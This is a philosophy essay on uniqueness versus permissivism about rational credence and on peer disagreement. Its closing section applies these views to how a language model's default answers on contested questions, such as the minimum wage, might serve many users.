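One reason to call someone's belief rational is to mark it as a belief worth adopting. Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, build an argument on this:

1. If you judge that someone's belief is rational, and that you have no relevant evidence they lack, you should adopt it.
2. Nobody can have two different credences in the same claim.
3. So if two people both have all your evidence and have different credences, you should not judge both credences rational.

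Suppose two economists have read everything you have read about the minimum wage, and one has a credence of 0.3 that it causes job losses while the other has 0.7. Greco and Hedden think that if you call both credences rational, as permissivism allows, you commit yourself to adopting both, which you cannot do.

In *Deference and Uniqueness*, Meacham objects that the first premise turns permissions into requirements. If you must bet on a fair coin at even odds, heads and tails are both rational choices, but it would be absurd to conclude that you must bet on both. Meacham prefers the principle that you should believe something if you think a better-informed person is required to believe it, and may believe it if you think they are merely permitted to. This principle is compatible with permissivism.

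Greco and Hedden think beliefs differ from choices because truth is the same for everyone, whereas people who choose different ice creams can both get what they like. They also ask why you should adopt an expert's credence if you know she gives simplicity more weight than you think it deserves. Permissivists could say, as Schoenfield does, that you should defer only to people who share your standards. Greco and Hedden reply that you would then treat rational people with other standards just as you treat irrational people, so calling them rational would not help you decide whom to believe.

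Meacham's objection succeeds against the rule as Greco and Hedden state it. Someone who thinks several credences are rational has no reason to accept that every permitted credence is required. But the objection leaves open why it is useful to know that a stranger is rational.

### Making testimony trustworthy

People often criticise each other's beliefs as irrational and praise beliefs they consider sensible. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, assume that such a widespread practice benefits people in some way, and they look for the best explanation of how.

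The purpose of criticising irrational beliefs cannot just be to make people consistent, because we also criticise conspiracy theorists whose stories are completely consistent. Nor can it just be to make people reliable. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant whose powers are highly reliable but who has no reason to think so. Many people would call the clairvoyant's beliefs irrational, but it would be strange to discourage those beliefs if reliability were all we wanted.

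Dogramaci and Horowitz think the answer is that we depend heavily on what other people tell us. If a colleague looks into Bob's office and reports that he is there, you can normally believe it as if you had looked yourself. This works because your colleague forms beliefs by the same reliable rules as you, so the report is what you would have concluded from the same evidence. They call someone you can rely on in this way an epistemic surrogate. Before relying on the clairvoyant, or anyone else who follows unusual rules, you would have to investigate their record, and by the time you finished you might have answered the question yourself.

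Shared rules also let people divide up the work. Different people can gather different evidence and exchange conclusions. A witness can forget the details behind a belief and still pass the belief on. After Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, others could accept the result without working through the proof. The argument is then:

1. It is useful to criticise irrational beliefs and encourage rational ones.
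2. The best explanation is that this makes other people's reports safe to accept without investigating each person.
3. It does this properly only if rational people with the same evidence would reach the same belief.
4. So we have good reason to accept uniqueness.

If permissivism were true, you would need to check people's standards even in a world where everyone was perfectly rational. Dogramaci and Horowitz admit that in our own world we may also have to check who is rational. But if uniqueness is true, there is less to check as people become more rational.

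A permissivist might suggest that people rely on those who share their standards and still call some outsiders rational. Dogramaci and Horowitz doubt that people do this. Someone who distrusts their sister's political opinions tends to say that Fox News has brainwashed her, not that she is rational in a different way. Dogramaci and Horowitz also see no point in praising outsiders' beliefs as rational if nobody will rely on them.

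The suggestion that approximate surrogates would be good enough is harder to answer. If all rational credences lay between 0.75 and 0.77, accepting a rational stranger's credence in place of the one you would have formed would add at most 0.02², or 0.0004, to your expected inaccuracy. If they lay between 0.3 and 0.7, it could add up to 0.16. So the need for trustworthy testimony is a strong argument against wide ranges of rational credence, but a very weak one against narrow ranges.

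Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that a single standard is no harder to enforce than a range, since people would have to know where the range begins and ends. They also think aiming high is worthwhile, just as a teacher who almost never gives an A+ gets better papers. That is a fair reason to hold people to a demanding standard, but a gain of 0.0004 is too small to explain why people everywhere criticise each other's beliefs.

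People could also need a common standard even if more than one standard is rational. Drivers benefit when everyone keeps to the same side of the road, but either side would do. Dogramaci and Horowitz would reject the comparison, because people think their own standards are the most reliable available, and drivers don't think this about their side of the road. But people with other standards think the same about theirs, so the argument gives everyone a reason to converge without showing which standard they should converge on.

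### Sources that many people consult

The argument matters most for sources with many readers, such as a weather service, an encyclopedia or an official forecaster. You can learn a friend's standards and allow for them, but most readers know little about a forecaster's standards, and the forecaster knows nothing about theirs. If uniqueness is true and the forecaster is fully rational, every reader without further evidence can rely on the same answer.

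If permissivism is true, the same answer can suit some readers better than others. Suppose a forecaster starts with a credence of 0.5 that a $17 minimum wage would reduce employment, reads the same studies that led Ben to 0.63 and Clara to 0.90, and publishes a credence of 0.8. If Ben and Clara had adopted 0.8 instead of reading the studies themselves, Ben would be more confident than his own standards support, and Clara would be less confident than hers support.

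Ben and Clara could correct for this if the forecaster also published its prior. A credence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by the forecaster's prior odds of 1 to 1 gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which Ben and Clara can each multiply by their own prior odds. So permissivists have a reason to want a public source to report the strength of its evidence as well as its conclusion. They also have a reason to worry about the size of its audience, because a popular source can move millions of people towards its own standards without their noticing, while a friend with unusual standards influences only a few.

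### The missing prior

For a Bayesian, uniqueness requires a single correct prior for every claim, and nobody has produced one. The obvious method is to treat all possibilities as equally likely until evidence distinguishes them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with this method using a factory that makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre long. If you know nothing else about the factory, how likely is it that the next cube has a side of at most 1/2 metre?

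If you spread your belief evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/2. But you could just as well describe the cubes by volume, which also lies between 0 and 1. A cube with a side of 1/2 has a volume of 1/8, so if you spread your belief evenly over volume, the answer is 1/8. If you spread it evenly over the area of a face, the answer is 1/4. The choice still matters after you receive evidence. The last column shows the answers after evidence that is four times as likely if the side is at most 1/2 as if it is longer.

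| Belief spread evenly over | Prior that the side is at most 1/2 | Credence after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 1/2 | 0.80 |
| Area of a face | 1/4 | 0.57 |
| Volume | 1/8 | 0.36 |

Schoenfield cites the case as a sign that there will often be no principled way to choose. In the mid-twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel tried to derive unique credences from plausible general principles. Schoenfield reports that many are now pessimistic about their project.

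Greco and Hedden suggest two ways for a defender of uniqueness to respond when considerations conflict. The defender can say that exactly one credence is rational but that it is indeterminate which one, or that the rational attitude covers a set of numbers, which for the cubes might be every number from 1/8 to 1/2.

But it is hard to say why the set should stop there. Spreading your belief evenly over the tenth power of the side gives a prior of 1/1024, and spreading it evenly over the square root gives about 0.71. Other powers give every probability between 0 and 1. A set that contained all of them would be useless, because it would still stretch from 0 to 1 after any evidence short of proof. Narrowing the set requires explaining why only some descriptions of a cube count, which was the original problem.

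### An answer nobody can find

According to Schoenfield, defenders of uniqueness generally concede that there may be no explanation of why a credence of 0.232 is rational and 0.233 is not. They can say that a right answer exists even if nobody can compute it, just as a beach has a definite number of grains of sand and the digits of pi that nobody has calculated have definite values. But the definition of pi fixes its digits, and nobody has a definition that would fix the correct prior.

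Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that moderate permissivists are no better off, since they would have to know where the permitted range begins and ends. As a practical method, they propose working out what you would believe if you had the evidence and treating that as the rational belief. If Ben and Clara both did this, they would settle on different credences, and each would think the other had made a mistake.

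The argument from testimony is weaker if nobody can identify the uniquely rational standard, because people cannot coordinate on a standard they can't identify. The benefits that Dogramaci and Horowitz describe come from sharing rules, and people could share reliable rules even if other rules were also rational. The more uniqueness depends on an answer that nobody can find, the less it helps explain why calling beliefs rational is useful. Uniqueness also gives little guidance in a particular dispute, since you could be sure that at most one of two disagreeing economists was fully rational and have no idea which.

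### Where the debate stands

Recent critics of permissivism have focused on the edges of the permitted range. Ginger Schultheis argued in 2018 that if you don't know exactly where the range ends, a credence near the edge might be irrational while one in the middle is safe, so it makes no sense to stay near the edge. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, thinks permissivists can block this argument, and that the issue depends on whether we should be certain that our credences are rational. Forrester (2023), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, argues that permissivists cannot explain why some evidence permits several attitudes, or how many it permits, and that calling the borders vague or unknown doesn't help. This challenge is serious, but defenders of uniqueness are in a weak position to press it if they can't explain why the evidence supports one particular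 attitude rather than another.

Permissivists have also answered the older arguments. *What Is the Value of Rationality?* (2022) argues that the principle of deference used against them is false, and also replies to Horowitz. In *Is Epistemic Permissivism a Consistent Position to Argue from?*, Wilson raises a different problem for permissivists. If they think their opponents are rational to accept uniqueness, they seem to have no grounds for asking them to give it up. Permissivists can reply that their opponents are rational but wrong, and that a new argument might change their minds. Wilson answers that if every argument counted as new evidence, people would stop sharing the same evidence whenever they argued, so permissive cases would only be "stable in silence".

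The philosophers most involved still disagree. In *Are You Now or Have You Ever Been an Impermissivist?* (2024), Dogramaci, Horowitz and Schoenfield all assume that accuracy is what matters and debate how calling beliefs rational promotes it. The arguments from testimony and accuracy make it harder to maintain that rational people can differ widely on the same evidence. They give much weaker support to the claim that rational people can never differ, which would require a single rational prior that nobody has yet found.

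## Should you change your mind when an equally competent person disagrees?

Whether or not uniqueness is true, two economists who disagree about the minimum wage have to decide how much weight to give each other's opinions. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) begins with an easier case. You and four friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill evenly. You and one of the friends each work out the shares in your heads. You get $43, and your friend gets $45. The two of you have done this many times and usually get the same answer, and when you don't, each of you is right about equally often. Neither of you is tired or has drunk more than the other, and you both feel as sure as usual. Christensen thinks you should now have roughly equal credence in the two answers.

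Most philosophers accept this verdict but disagree about why it holds and how far it extends. Conciliationism is the view that you should move your credence towards a peer's when you learn that they disagree. On a steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your original credence.

### Equal weight

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a strict version of conciliationism called the equal weight view. On this view, you should set aside your reasoning about a question and estimate your chance of being right if you and a friend disagreed about it. If the answer is 50%, you count your friend as a peer, and you should be 50% confident that you are right when you disagree. The rule also covers people who are not peers. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would expect to be right in 80% of your disagreements on hot days, you should be 80% confident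 when you disagree on a hot day.

Elga's main argument uses a series of horse races. You and a friend judge who won each one, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident you were right whenever you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them and be almost certain that you were the better judge. But nobody has told you who won any of the races. It is absurd that you could discover that you were the better judge just by counting disagreements, so the 70% must have been too high.

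Christensen reaches a similar conclusion by imagining two doctors. You give diagnosis A a credence of 0.65 and diagnosis B 0.35, while your colleague gives A 0.35 and B 0.65. If you knew that your colleague was slightly more reliable than you, your patient would want you to treat B. You should therefore move more than halfway towards someone slightly better than you, so it is hard to see why you should move much less than halfway towards an equal.

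The equal-weight view seems to go wrong if your friend at the restaurant says each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill, because you would be right to dismiss that answer. Christensen's explanation is that you have checked your answer against the total, a much safer method than mental arithmetic, and your friend probably has not. Elga's is that, before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in any disagreement where the other person's answer struck you as absurd. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, also defends equal weight but finds both explanations inadequate. Elga accepts that his explanation has an awkward consequence. If each of you finds the other's answer absurd, and such disputes have gone either way equally often in the past, you should be back at 50% confidence that you are right.

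### Standing firm

Almost every political or philosophical opinion has able opponents, so giving their judgment as much weight as your own seems to mean giving up most of your convictions. Steadfast views are attractive mainly because they avoid this. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, whom Christensen quotes, knows that people who reject his political beliefs have the same arguments and are at least as good at assessing them. He concludes that he must have "some sort of incommunicable insight" that they lack. The steadfast position is probably strongest for a philosopher who has studied every argument on a question for decades and still finds one side's convincing.

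However, van Inwagen's only evidence that his opponents lack the insight is that they disagree with him, and they could say the same about him. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* raises another objection to refusing to change your mind. If one palaeontologist can dismiss another's opinion so easily, the disagreement gives him no reason to look for his own mistakes.

Thomas Kelly once held a different steadfast position, which Elga calls the right reasons view. On this view, if you assessed the evidence correctly and your peer didn't, you may keep your belief and your peer should change theirs. Kelly's best case for it involves Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that divides philosophers into "one-boxers" and "two-boxers". In one imagined world, opinion is evenly split. In another, everyone finds the case for one-boxing convincing, though the arguments are the same. Kelly thought that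 a student who had studied the arguments should be no more confident of one-boxing in the second world, because the worlds differ only in what people happen to believe.

Christensen replies that the student in the unanimous world knows only that an equally able person could disagree, which is true of any claim. When one actually does disagree, it becomes more likely that you have made a mistake. Suppose you are dining with 17 expert mental calculators, and you get $43 but they all get $45. It would be irrational to remain as sure of $43 as before, even if $43 is correct. This is a convincing objection to the right reasons view, at least if the view allows you to ignore your peers completely.

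### The total evidence view

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly now agrees that reasoning correctly does not entitle you to ignore everyone else. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture. The proof is sound, but one colleague after another independently checks it and declares it unsound. The mathematician should then be less certain than before anyone else had seen the proof.

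But on Kelly's total evidence view, your credence should depend on both other people's opinions and the evidence they are based on. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. Your credence is 0.2, but your peer has misread the evidence and has a credence of 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly thinks your peer should move further than you.

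The total evidence view looks best when both people are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports only 0.3, but one peer has a credence of 0.7 and the other 0.9. They split the difference and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, as Kelly reads it, 0.8 is now the rational credence for both, although neither has any good reason for it. Kelly extends the objection to a single person. If several peers should always adopt the average of their opinions, then a competent person who knows of no other opinions should adopt the average of one, which is their own. Any belief that a competent person held would then be rational.

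These objections refute the claim that averaging is enough to make a credence rational, but a conciliationist doesn't need that claim. Christensen says that someone who misjudges the evidence and then ignores a peer has made two mistakes. On this account, the peers at 0.8 have corrected the second mistake but not the first. The total evidence view also gives little practical guidance. In the case of 0.2 and 0.8, each person believes they are the one who read the evidence correctly, so if both try to follow Kelly's advice, each will expect the other to move further.

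### Evidence about your own reliability

Disagreement is one kind of higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your own thinking on a question is. Christensen gives an example that doesn't involve other people's opinions. A doctor works out a patient's dose, then learns that she herself has taken a drug that causes 99% of people to make mistakes in such calculations. She has to get the dose checked, even if she is among the other 1% and the dose is right. Redoing the calculation herself wouldn't settle the matter, because the drug would affect that too.

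Conciliationists therefore usually accept some kind of independence principle, which says that you can't use the disputed reasoning to judge whether you or your peer is more likely to have made the mistake. You can use your friend's track record or the amount of wine you have each drunk, but you can't argue that the share is $43 and so your friend must be wrong. In Marshall's interview *Disagreement*, Christensen admits that he has not found a precise, general version of this principle that he is happy with. The difficulty is that you have to rely on some of your own thinking to judge the rest. If you learned that a drug had distorted all of your reasoning, including your reasoning about what to do next, you would have no reliable reasoning left to judge with.

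Conciliationism also seems to give its own defenders reason to doubt it. *Epistemology of Disagreement* and *Reflection and Disagreement* defend versions of it, but other able philosophers know the same arguments and reject those versions. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* presses this objection against the equal weight view. It also considers the reply that critics such as Kelly have a blind spot about disagreement, since they reject arguments that look good. But if their rejection of those arguments is the only evidence of a blind spot, a conciliationist who gives this reply violates the independence principle.

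Christensen accepts the consequence. He tells Marshall that he is less confident of conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists accepted it, though he suspects he is still more confident than it permits. He denies that this makes the view false. Suppose you thought about a question for a few minutes while high, then learned that 100 sober, better-informed people had studied it at length and all independently rejected your answer. A principle that requires you to give up your belief in this case is surely correct. Yet it would also require you to give up the principle itself if 100 such people rejected it.

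This shows that a true principle can sometimes require people to doubt it, but not how far a half-convinced conciliationist should move in the next disagreement. In a later paper, Elga proposed that a rule for responding to disagreement should make an exception for disagreement about the rule itself. That would stop the view from undermining itself, but critics can ask why this one subject deserves an exception.

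### How to combine two credences

Splitting the difference is simple with $43 and $45, but there are several ways to do it with credences. Ben and Clara started with priors of 0.3 and 0.7, read the same minimum wage studies, and ended up at about 0.63 and 0.90. What should they believe if they give each other equal weight?

The simplest method is to average their credences, which gives about 0.77. They could instead average the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Ben's odds are 12/7 and Clara's are 28/3, so the product is 16 and the new odds are 4, which is a credence of 0.80.

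In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) introduce a family of rules, the simplest of which just multiplies the peers' odds. For the economists, this gives odds of 16, or a credence of about 0.94, which is higher than either economist's. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. Multiplying the odds follows from Bayes' rule if you treat a peer's report as evidence with a likelihood ratio equal to the peer's odds.

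The rules also differ when one person has no opinion either way. Kelly imagines an atheist whose credence that God exists is 0.1 meeting an agnostic whose credence is 0.5. The table gives the result of each rule for both pairs.

| Rule | Ben (0.63) and Clara (0.90) | Atheist (0.10) and agnostic (0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the credences | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Average the log odds | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Multiply the odds | 0.94 | 0.10 |

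Multiplying leaves the atheist's credence at 0.10 because it treats the agnostic's credence of 0.5 as adding no evidence. That would be reasonable if the agnostic had never thought about the question, but not if they had studied all the arguments and found them evenly balanced.

Synergy is correct when peers have independent evidence. Suppose two doctors each start with a credence of 0.5 that a patient has a certain disease. They run separate tests, and each gets a result with a likelihood ratio of 4, so each reaches 0.80. If the results are independent, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16, and both should move to 0.94. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that, for opinions about objective chances, multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to yours. You can then benefit from that evidence without hearing what it was.

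Ben and Clara have no separate evidence to add. Ben's odds are his prior odds of 3/7 times the studies' likelihood ratio of 4, and Clara's are her prior odds of 7/3 times the same 4. Multiplying their odds together gives 3/7 × 7/3 × 4 × 4. The priors cancel, leaving 4 × 4, which counts the same studies twice. Someone who started at 0.5 and read those studies once would be at 0.80, the same credence as averaging Ben's and Clara's log odds gives.

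Another advantage of averaging log odds over averaging credences is that the result doesn't depend on whether peers average before or after they see the evidence. If Ben and Clara had averaged their prior credences, they would both have started at 0.5 and reached 0.80 after reading the studies. If they read the studies first and then average their credences, they end up at 0.77. This difference is odd, because the information is the same in both cases. So averaging log odds suits peers who share all their evidence, and multiplying odds suits peers with independent evidence and even starting odds. Most experts share some of their evidence, so they should end up in between, but to work out where, they would need to know how much they share.

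None of these rules is part of the definition of equal weight. Elga says his view does not in general require people to average their credences, because people's reliability varies by subject.

### Agreeing to disagree

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule cannot have different credences in a claim if those credences are common knowledge. This holds even if their evidence differs. Common knowledge means that both people know the two credences, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

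Two analysts each start with a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and each knows the other's starting point. One reads a study with a likelihood ratio of 4 and announces a credence of 0.80. The other reads an independent study with a ratio of 1/2 and announces 0.33. From these announcements, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Both then arrive at odds of 4 × 1/2 = 2, or a credence of 0.67, without having seen each other's study. The average of their announcements would have been 0.57, so Aumann's theorem does not imply that people who disagree should average their credences.

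Permissivists reject the assumption of a common prior. They can accept that two rational people might share one, but not that rationality requires it. They don't particularly object to assuming common knowledge, although real people may seldom have it in this strict sense. Ben and Clara could tell each other their priors, their likelihood ratio and their conclusions, and remain at 0.63 and 0.90. Ben learns nothing new about wages from Clara's announcement, because he already knows the studies and can see that the rest of her confidence comes from her prior.

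The theorem can't settle the dispute over uniqueness because it assumes what permissivists deny. It also assumes that both people update perfectly, so it doesn't apply to the restaurant case, where at least one diner has made an arithmetic mistake.

### Does conciliationism need uniqueness?

If uniqueness is true and someone with your evidence has a different credence, at least one of you has responded to the evidence imperfectly. If you also think the two of you were equally likely to respond correctly, you have a clear reason to doubt yourself. Permissivism seems to remove this reason, because you might both have responded perfectly.

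Kelly uses this to argue that conciliationism depends on uniqueness. Suppose you have a credence of 0.7 in a claim, your peer's is slightly lower, and you each already recognise that the other's credence is reasonable too. On the equal weight view, you should both move toward each other's credence when you meet. Kelly sees no reason to, since neither of you has learned that anything was wrong with your own. He thinks defenders of equal weight must therefore deny that such a case is possible, which commits them to uniqueness and makes their view far less obvious than it seems in the restaurant case.

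Christensen assumed uniqueness in 2007 but argued that conciliationism could survive without it. Even if the evidence permits a range of credences, two people may be too far apart to both be within it. If they could both fit only at opposite ends, the distance between them is some evidence that one of them is outside the range. Suppose a reader of the minimum wage literature thinks that rational priors lie somewhere around 0.3 to 0.7 but isn't sure of the exact limits. Ben and Clara started at the two ends, so the reader should suspect that one of them went too far. Wilson, a critic of permissivism, gives a similar example. If eight jurors split evenly, a permissivist could think both verdicts rational, but if they split seven to one, the permissivist might suspect that the lone dissenter is being irrational.

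Christensen also argues from a version of the doctors' disagreement in which one doctor gives more weight to simplicity and the other to how well a diagnosis fits the data. If you favour the simpler diagnosis and its treatment is excruciatingly painful, it would be wrong to order that treatment while admitting that the evidence supports your colleague's opinion just as well. Christensen asks whether you think your colleague's way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate as yours. If you do, you have no reason to think that you are more likely to be right this time, and if you don't, it is unclear why you would call it equally rational.

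A permissivist could answer the second question by saying that some rational methods are more accurate than others. But in the first case, where both methods are equally accurate, the doctors have reason to adjust their views even if both are perfectly rational. Christensen has since concluded that accuracy is what matters, and now thinks that conciliationism and uniqueness are largely separate issues. He gives Marshall the example of two weather forecasters who disagree about tomorrow's rain. An oracle assures them that both forecasts are rational responses to the data, and in their past disagreements each has been right equally often. Each should still become less confident, because the oracle hasn't told them whose forecast is likely to be accurate.

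The permissivists Titelbaum and Kopec illustrate this with numbers. In a version of their Reasoning Room, nine of the ten people always have a credence of 0.9 in the truth, and the tenth always has 0.1. You have a credence of 0.9 in some claim, and you ask one of the others at random. If the claim is true, you are in the majority, and the chance of picking the one dissenter is 1/9. If it is false, you are the dissenter, so anyone you pick will disagree with you. Disagreement is therefore nine times as likely if the claim is false, so meeting it lowers your odds from 9:1 to 1:1 and your credence to 0.5. If the other person agrees with you, you can't be the dissenter, so your credence should rise to 1.

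If you pick someone in the room at random and they disagree with you, that is a reason to change your mind, because it makes it more likely that you are the odd one out. You already knew that at least one person in the room disagreed with you, and that alone was no reason to change your mind. Both of you can move your credence to 0.5 without thinking that either of you had been irrational.

Conciliationism therefore does not need uniqueness, but these cases depend on good track records. Ben and Clara have no track record on a $17 minimum wage, since nobody has tried one nationwide. If uniqueness is true, Ben knows that at most one of their priors was rational, and he needs a reason to think it was his. If permissivism is true, he can accept that Clara's prior was rational without accepting that it is as good a guide to the truth as his own. Uniqueness matters most in disagreements like this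 one, where people know each other's reasoning but have no independent way to compare their accuracy.

### Who is a peer on moral and political questions?

To count someone as a peer, you need to judge how reliable they are without relying on your own answer to the disputed question. This is easy for arithmetic and fairly easy for weather forecasts, but Elga argues that it is much harder for abortion. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions too. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to get it right, so she doesn't count her as a peer.

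Some complain that the equal weight view would force people to suspend judgment on everything controversial. Elga answers that the people you count as peers on a political question tend to be those who already agree with you on related ones. When these peers disagree with you, you should take it seriously, and Elga thinks the view still requires far more deference than most people show.

One objection is that Ann is not entitled to assume she is right about the related questions, so she should set them all aside before asking how reliable Beth is. Elga replies that setting them aside would remove so much of Ann's moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion left about Beth's moral judgment. She might know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether that makes someone better at ethics is partly an ethical question.

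Elga's reply explains why the equal weight view does not require Ann to suspend judgment, but it gives her no reason to be confident. Without a neutral way to compare herself with Beth, she has no neutral reason to think she is more reliable. Beth can dismiss Ann on the same grounds, and at least one of them is wrong if the question has a correct answer. Christensen, by contrast, concludes that people should hold many of their opinions less firmly on subjects such as morality, politics and economics. He thinks disagreement is common in these subjects because the evidence is thin or because emotion and limited ability make people bad at judging it.

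The number of people who disagree also matters. In a dispute with one friend, you may know that you are sober and have thought hard about the question, without being sure the same is true of your friend. Christensen, drawing on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, points out that this advantage almost disappears when large groups disagree, because you know little more about most people on your own side than about those on the other. Elga thinks that if 99 people you regard as peers have each assessed a question independently, their view should far outweigh yours. But members of a party or a church have often learned their opinions from each other, so 99 of them may provide much less evidence than 99 people who worked alone.

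Dividing a controversy into parts helps you see where you can check people's reliability. In the assisted dying debate, researchers can find out which doctors reliably predict whether patients will die within six months by comparing their predictions with what happened. Researchers can also score economists' forecasts of job losses, though less often and with less clear results. Nobody can similarly score people's views on how much weight a dying person's choice should carry. You can still look for carelessness, prejudice or ignorance of the arguments, but you may find none on either side.

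## What do these theories imply for one model that answers everyone?

Ben and Clara only have to settle their own opinions. A chatbot's default answer about the minimum wage goes to people who started where Ben or Clara did, and to people who have never thought about the question. Philosophers did not design their theories of disagreement for this case, but the theories still have implications for it if we assume that a default answer should help users believe what it is rational for them to believe.

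### What each pair of views recommends

If uniqueness is true, every user without further evidence should have the same credence that a $17 minimum wage would reduce employment, so the ideal default answer states that credence. The answer should also give reasons, because some users have further evidence. A café owner who knows how local employers reacted to the last increase can combine that evidence with the model's answer only if she knows what the answer is based on.

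But the model may not have found the right credence. Suppose that, after its best analysis, it thinks the evidence is equally likely to support 0.6 or 0.9. It should then report both figures, which will look like a permissivist's range. A defender of uniqueness will think the range reflects the model's ignorance about the right credence, and that better reasoning could remove this ignorance without new evidence. A permissivist may think every credence in the range is rational, in which case better reasoning might not narrow it.

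If permissivism is true, Ben's 0.63 and Clara's 0.90 may both be rational, and a model that reports only 0.80 leaves both out. Like any public source, it would be more informative if it also reported how strongly the studies favour job losses, which users could apply to their own starting points.

Conciliationists add that one economist's conclusion is a poor guide when equally competent economists reject it. They think the answer should give a credence that pools expert opinion, such as the 0.80 from averaging Ben's and Clara's log odds. Many users have no earlier opinion to revise, so the pooled figure would be their first credence.

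A steadfast view lets people keep a belief when others disagree because they have assessed the arguments themselves. Someone who has read only a model's verdict hasn't done this, so the model serves them better by laying out the arguments. Willis (2026), in *Bridging the Divide*, similarly sees language models as a way for people to test reasons and explore opposing views without the social consequences of arguing with a colleague or relative.

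| | Uniqueness | Permissivism |
|---|---|---|
| Conciliationism | One pooled expert credence, as the best estimate of what the evidence supports | The range of expert credences, with a pooled figure as a guide to accuracy |
| Steadfast view | The credence the arguments best support, with the arguments set out for checking | The arguments, the strength of the evidence, and the credence that follows from each starting point |

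The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises a problem in *The Complexity of Agreement* for a model that keeps its own credence when experts disagree with it, as a steadfast view might also seem to allow. He asks how you can favour your own prior over another person's when, for all you know, someone "switched" the two by accident at birth. This is close to a model's real situation, because a company chose its training text and raters, and other choices would have produced a different starting point. A good track record would be a reason to trust the model anyway, but nobody has one on this question.

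### What does not follow

Permissivism does not imply that a model should give opposing positions equal time. Ben and Clara both think job losses are more likely than not, so an answer that presented the question as evenly balanced would misrepresent both their views. With stronger evidence, the range could narrow to between 0.98 and 0.996, and there would be almost nothing to say for the other side.

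Permissivism also doesn't imply that a model should decline to answer. If several credences are rational, users have more to learn from an answer, because they need to know the limits of the rational range and what produces that range. A model that declined to answer would leave them with whatever they believed before, including credences that no reasonable standards permit.

It doesn't support agreeing with the user either. A user who states a credence of 0.90 may have reached it as Clara did or by reading one leaflet, and the model can't tell which from the number. Even if the credence is rational, agreement alone would hide that someone with the same evidence could rationally have a credence of 0.63.

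Uniqueness does not justify a confident verdict, because the one rational credence might be 0.5. If it is 0.63, saying that jobs would disappear leaves out a 37% chance that they would not. If able economists keep reaching different conclusions, anyone who claims to have found the right credence has reason to doubt it, and so does anyone relying on a model that presents its credence as the right one.

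Conciliationism supports a pooled expert view only when somebody can identify the experts without first answering the disputed question. Nobody can do this for moral questions the way researchers can for medical predictions, so a pooled figure on whether the law should allow euthanasia would mostly reflect whose views were included.

Steadfast views also give only weak support for laying out the arguments, because assessing arguments takes skill. A reader without training in statistics who studies the dispute over population and job counts may end up with a less accurate credence than one who accepts the pooled figure. An answer could include both the arguments and the pooled figure, but users would then have to decide how far to trust their own assessment.

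### When a range changes a decision

Suppose a county is deciding whether to open a retraining scheme before the minimum wage rises. The scheme will bring a net benefit of B if the rise eliminates jobs and waste C if it doesn't. By the same calculation that gave the thresholds for belief, the county should open the scheme if its credence in job losses is above the action threshold, C / (B + C).

If the possible waste equals the possible benefit, the threshold is 0.5. Ben's 0.63 and Clara's 0.90 are both above it, so the county should open the scheme whichever credence it uses. If the possible waste is four times the benefit, the threshold is 0.8, which lies within the range between Ben's and Clara's credences, so the decision depends on which one the county uses. With a benefit of 1 and a waste of 4, the scheme's expected value is about −0.84 on Ben's credence and +0.52 on Clara's.

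A single pooled number would be misleading here. Averaging the log odds gives exactly 0.80, which makes opening the scheme and rejecting it look equally good, although one economist has clear reason to reject it and the other to open it. Averaging the credences gives 0.77, which would lead the county to reject the scheme. The decision would then depend on a choice between two formulas that the county had probably never heard of.

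A model given the county's costs can work out whether the range affects the county's decision. But a default answer goes to people whose thresholds are unknown, and some of those thresholds will lie between 0.63 and 0.90. This is a practical reason to report the range, and defenders of uniqueness can accept it if they are unsure which credence is right.

Explaining where a range comes from is harder than stating it. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) studied forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events. They had models forecast each outcome many times and looked for the factual questions on which the forecasts took different sides. When they asked models to predict those questions in advance, the predictions matched the questions they had found less often than randomly shuffled labels would have. Models did better after reading one forecast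 but still missed many of the questions. So a model that names the assumptions behind its uncertainty without comparing several attempts may name the wrong ones. On the minimum wage, it can partly avoid this problem by reporting disagreements that economists have already traced, such as whether to divide jobs by population.

### Three aims for a model with many users

Computer scientists have raised similar questions. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguished three ways a model could serve people with different values and perspectives. It could cover every reasonable answer, which they called Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. It could give each answer as often as people in a particular population do. Or it could answer faithfully from a specified viewpoint.

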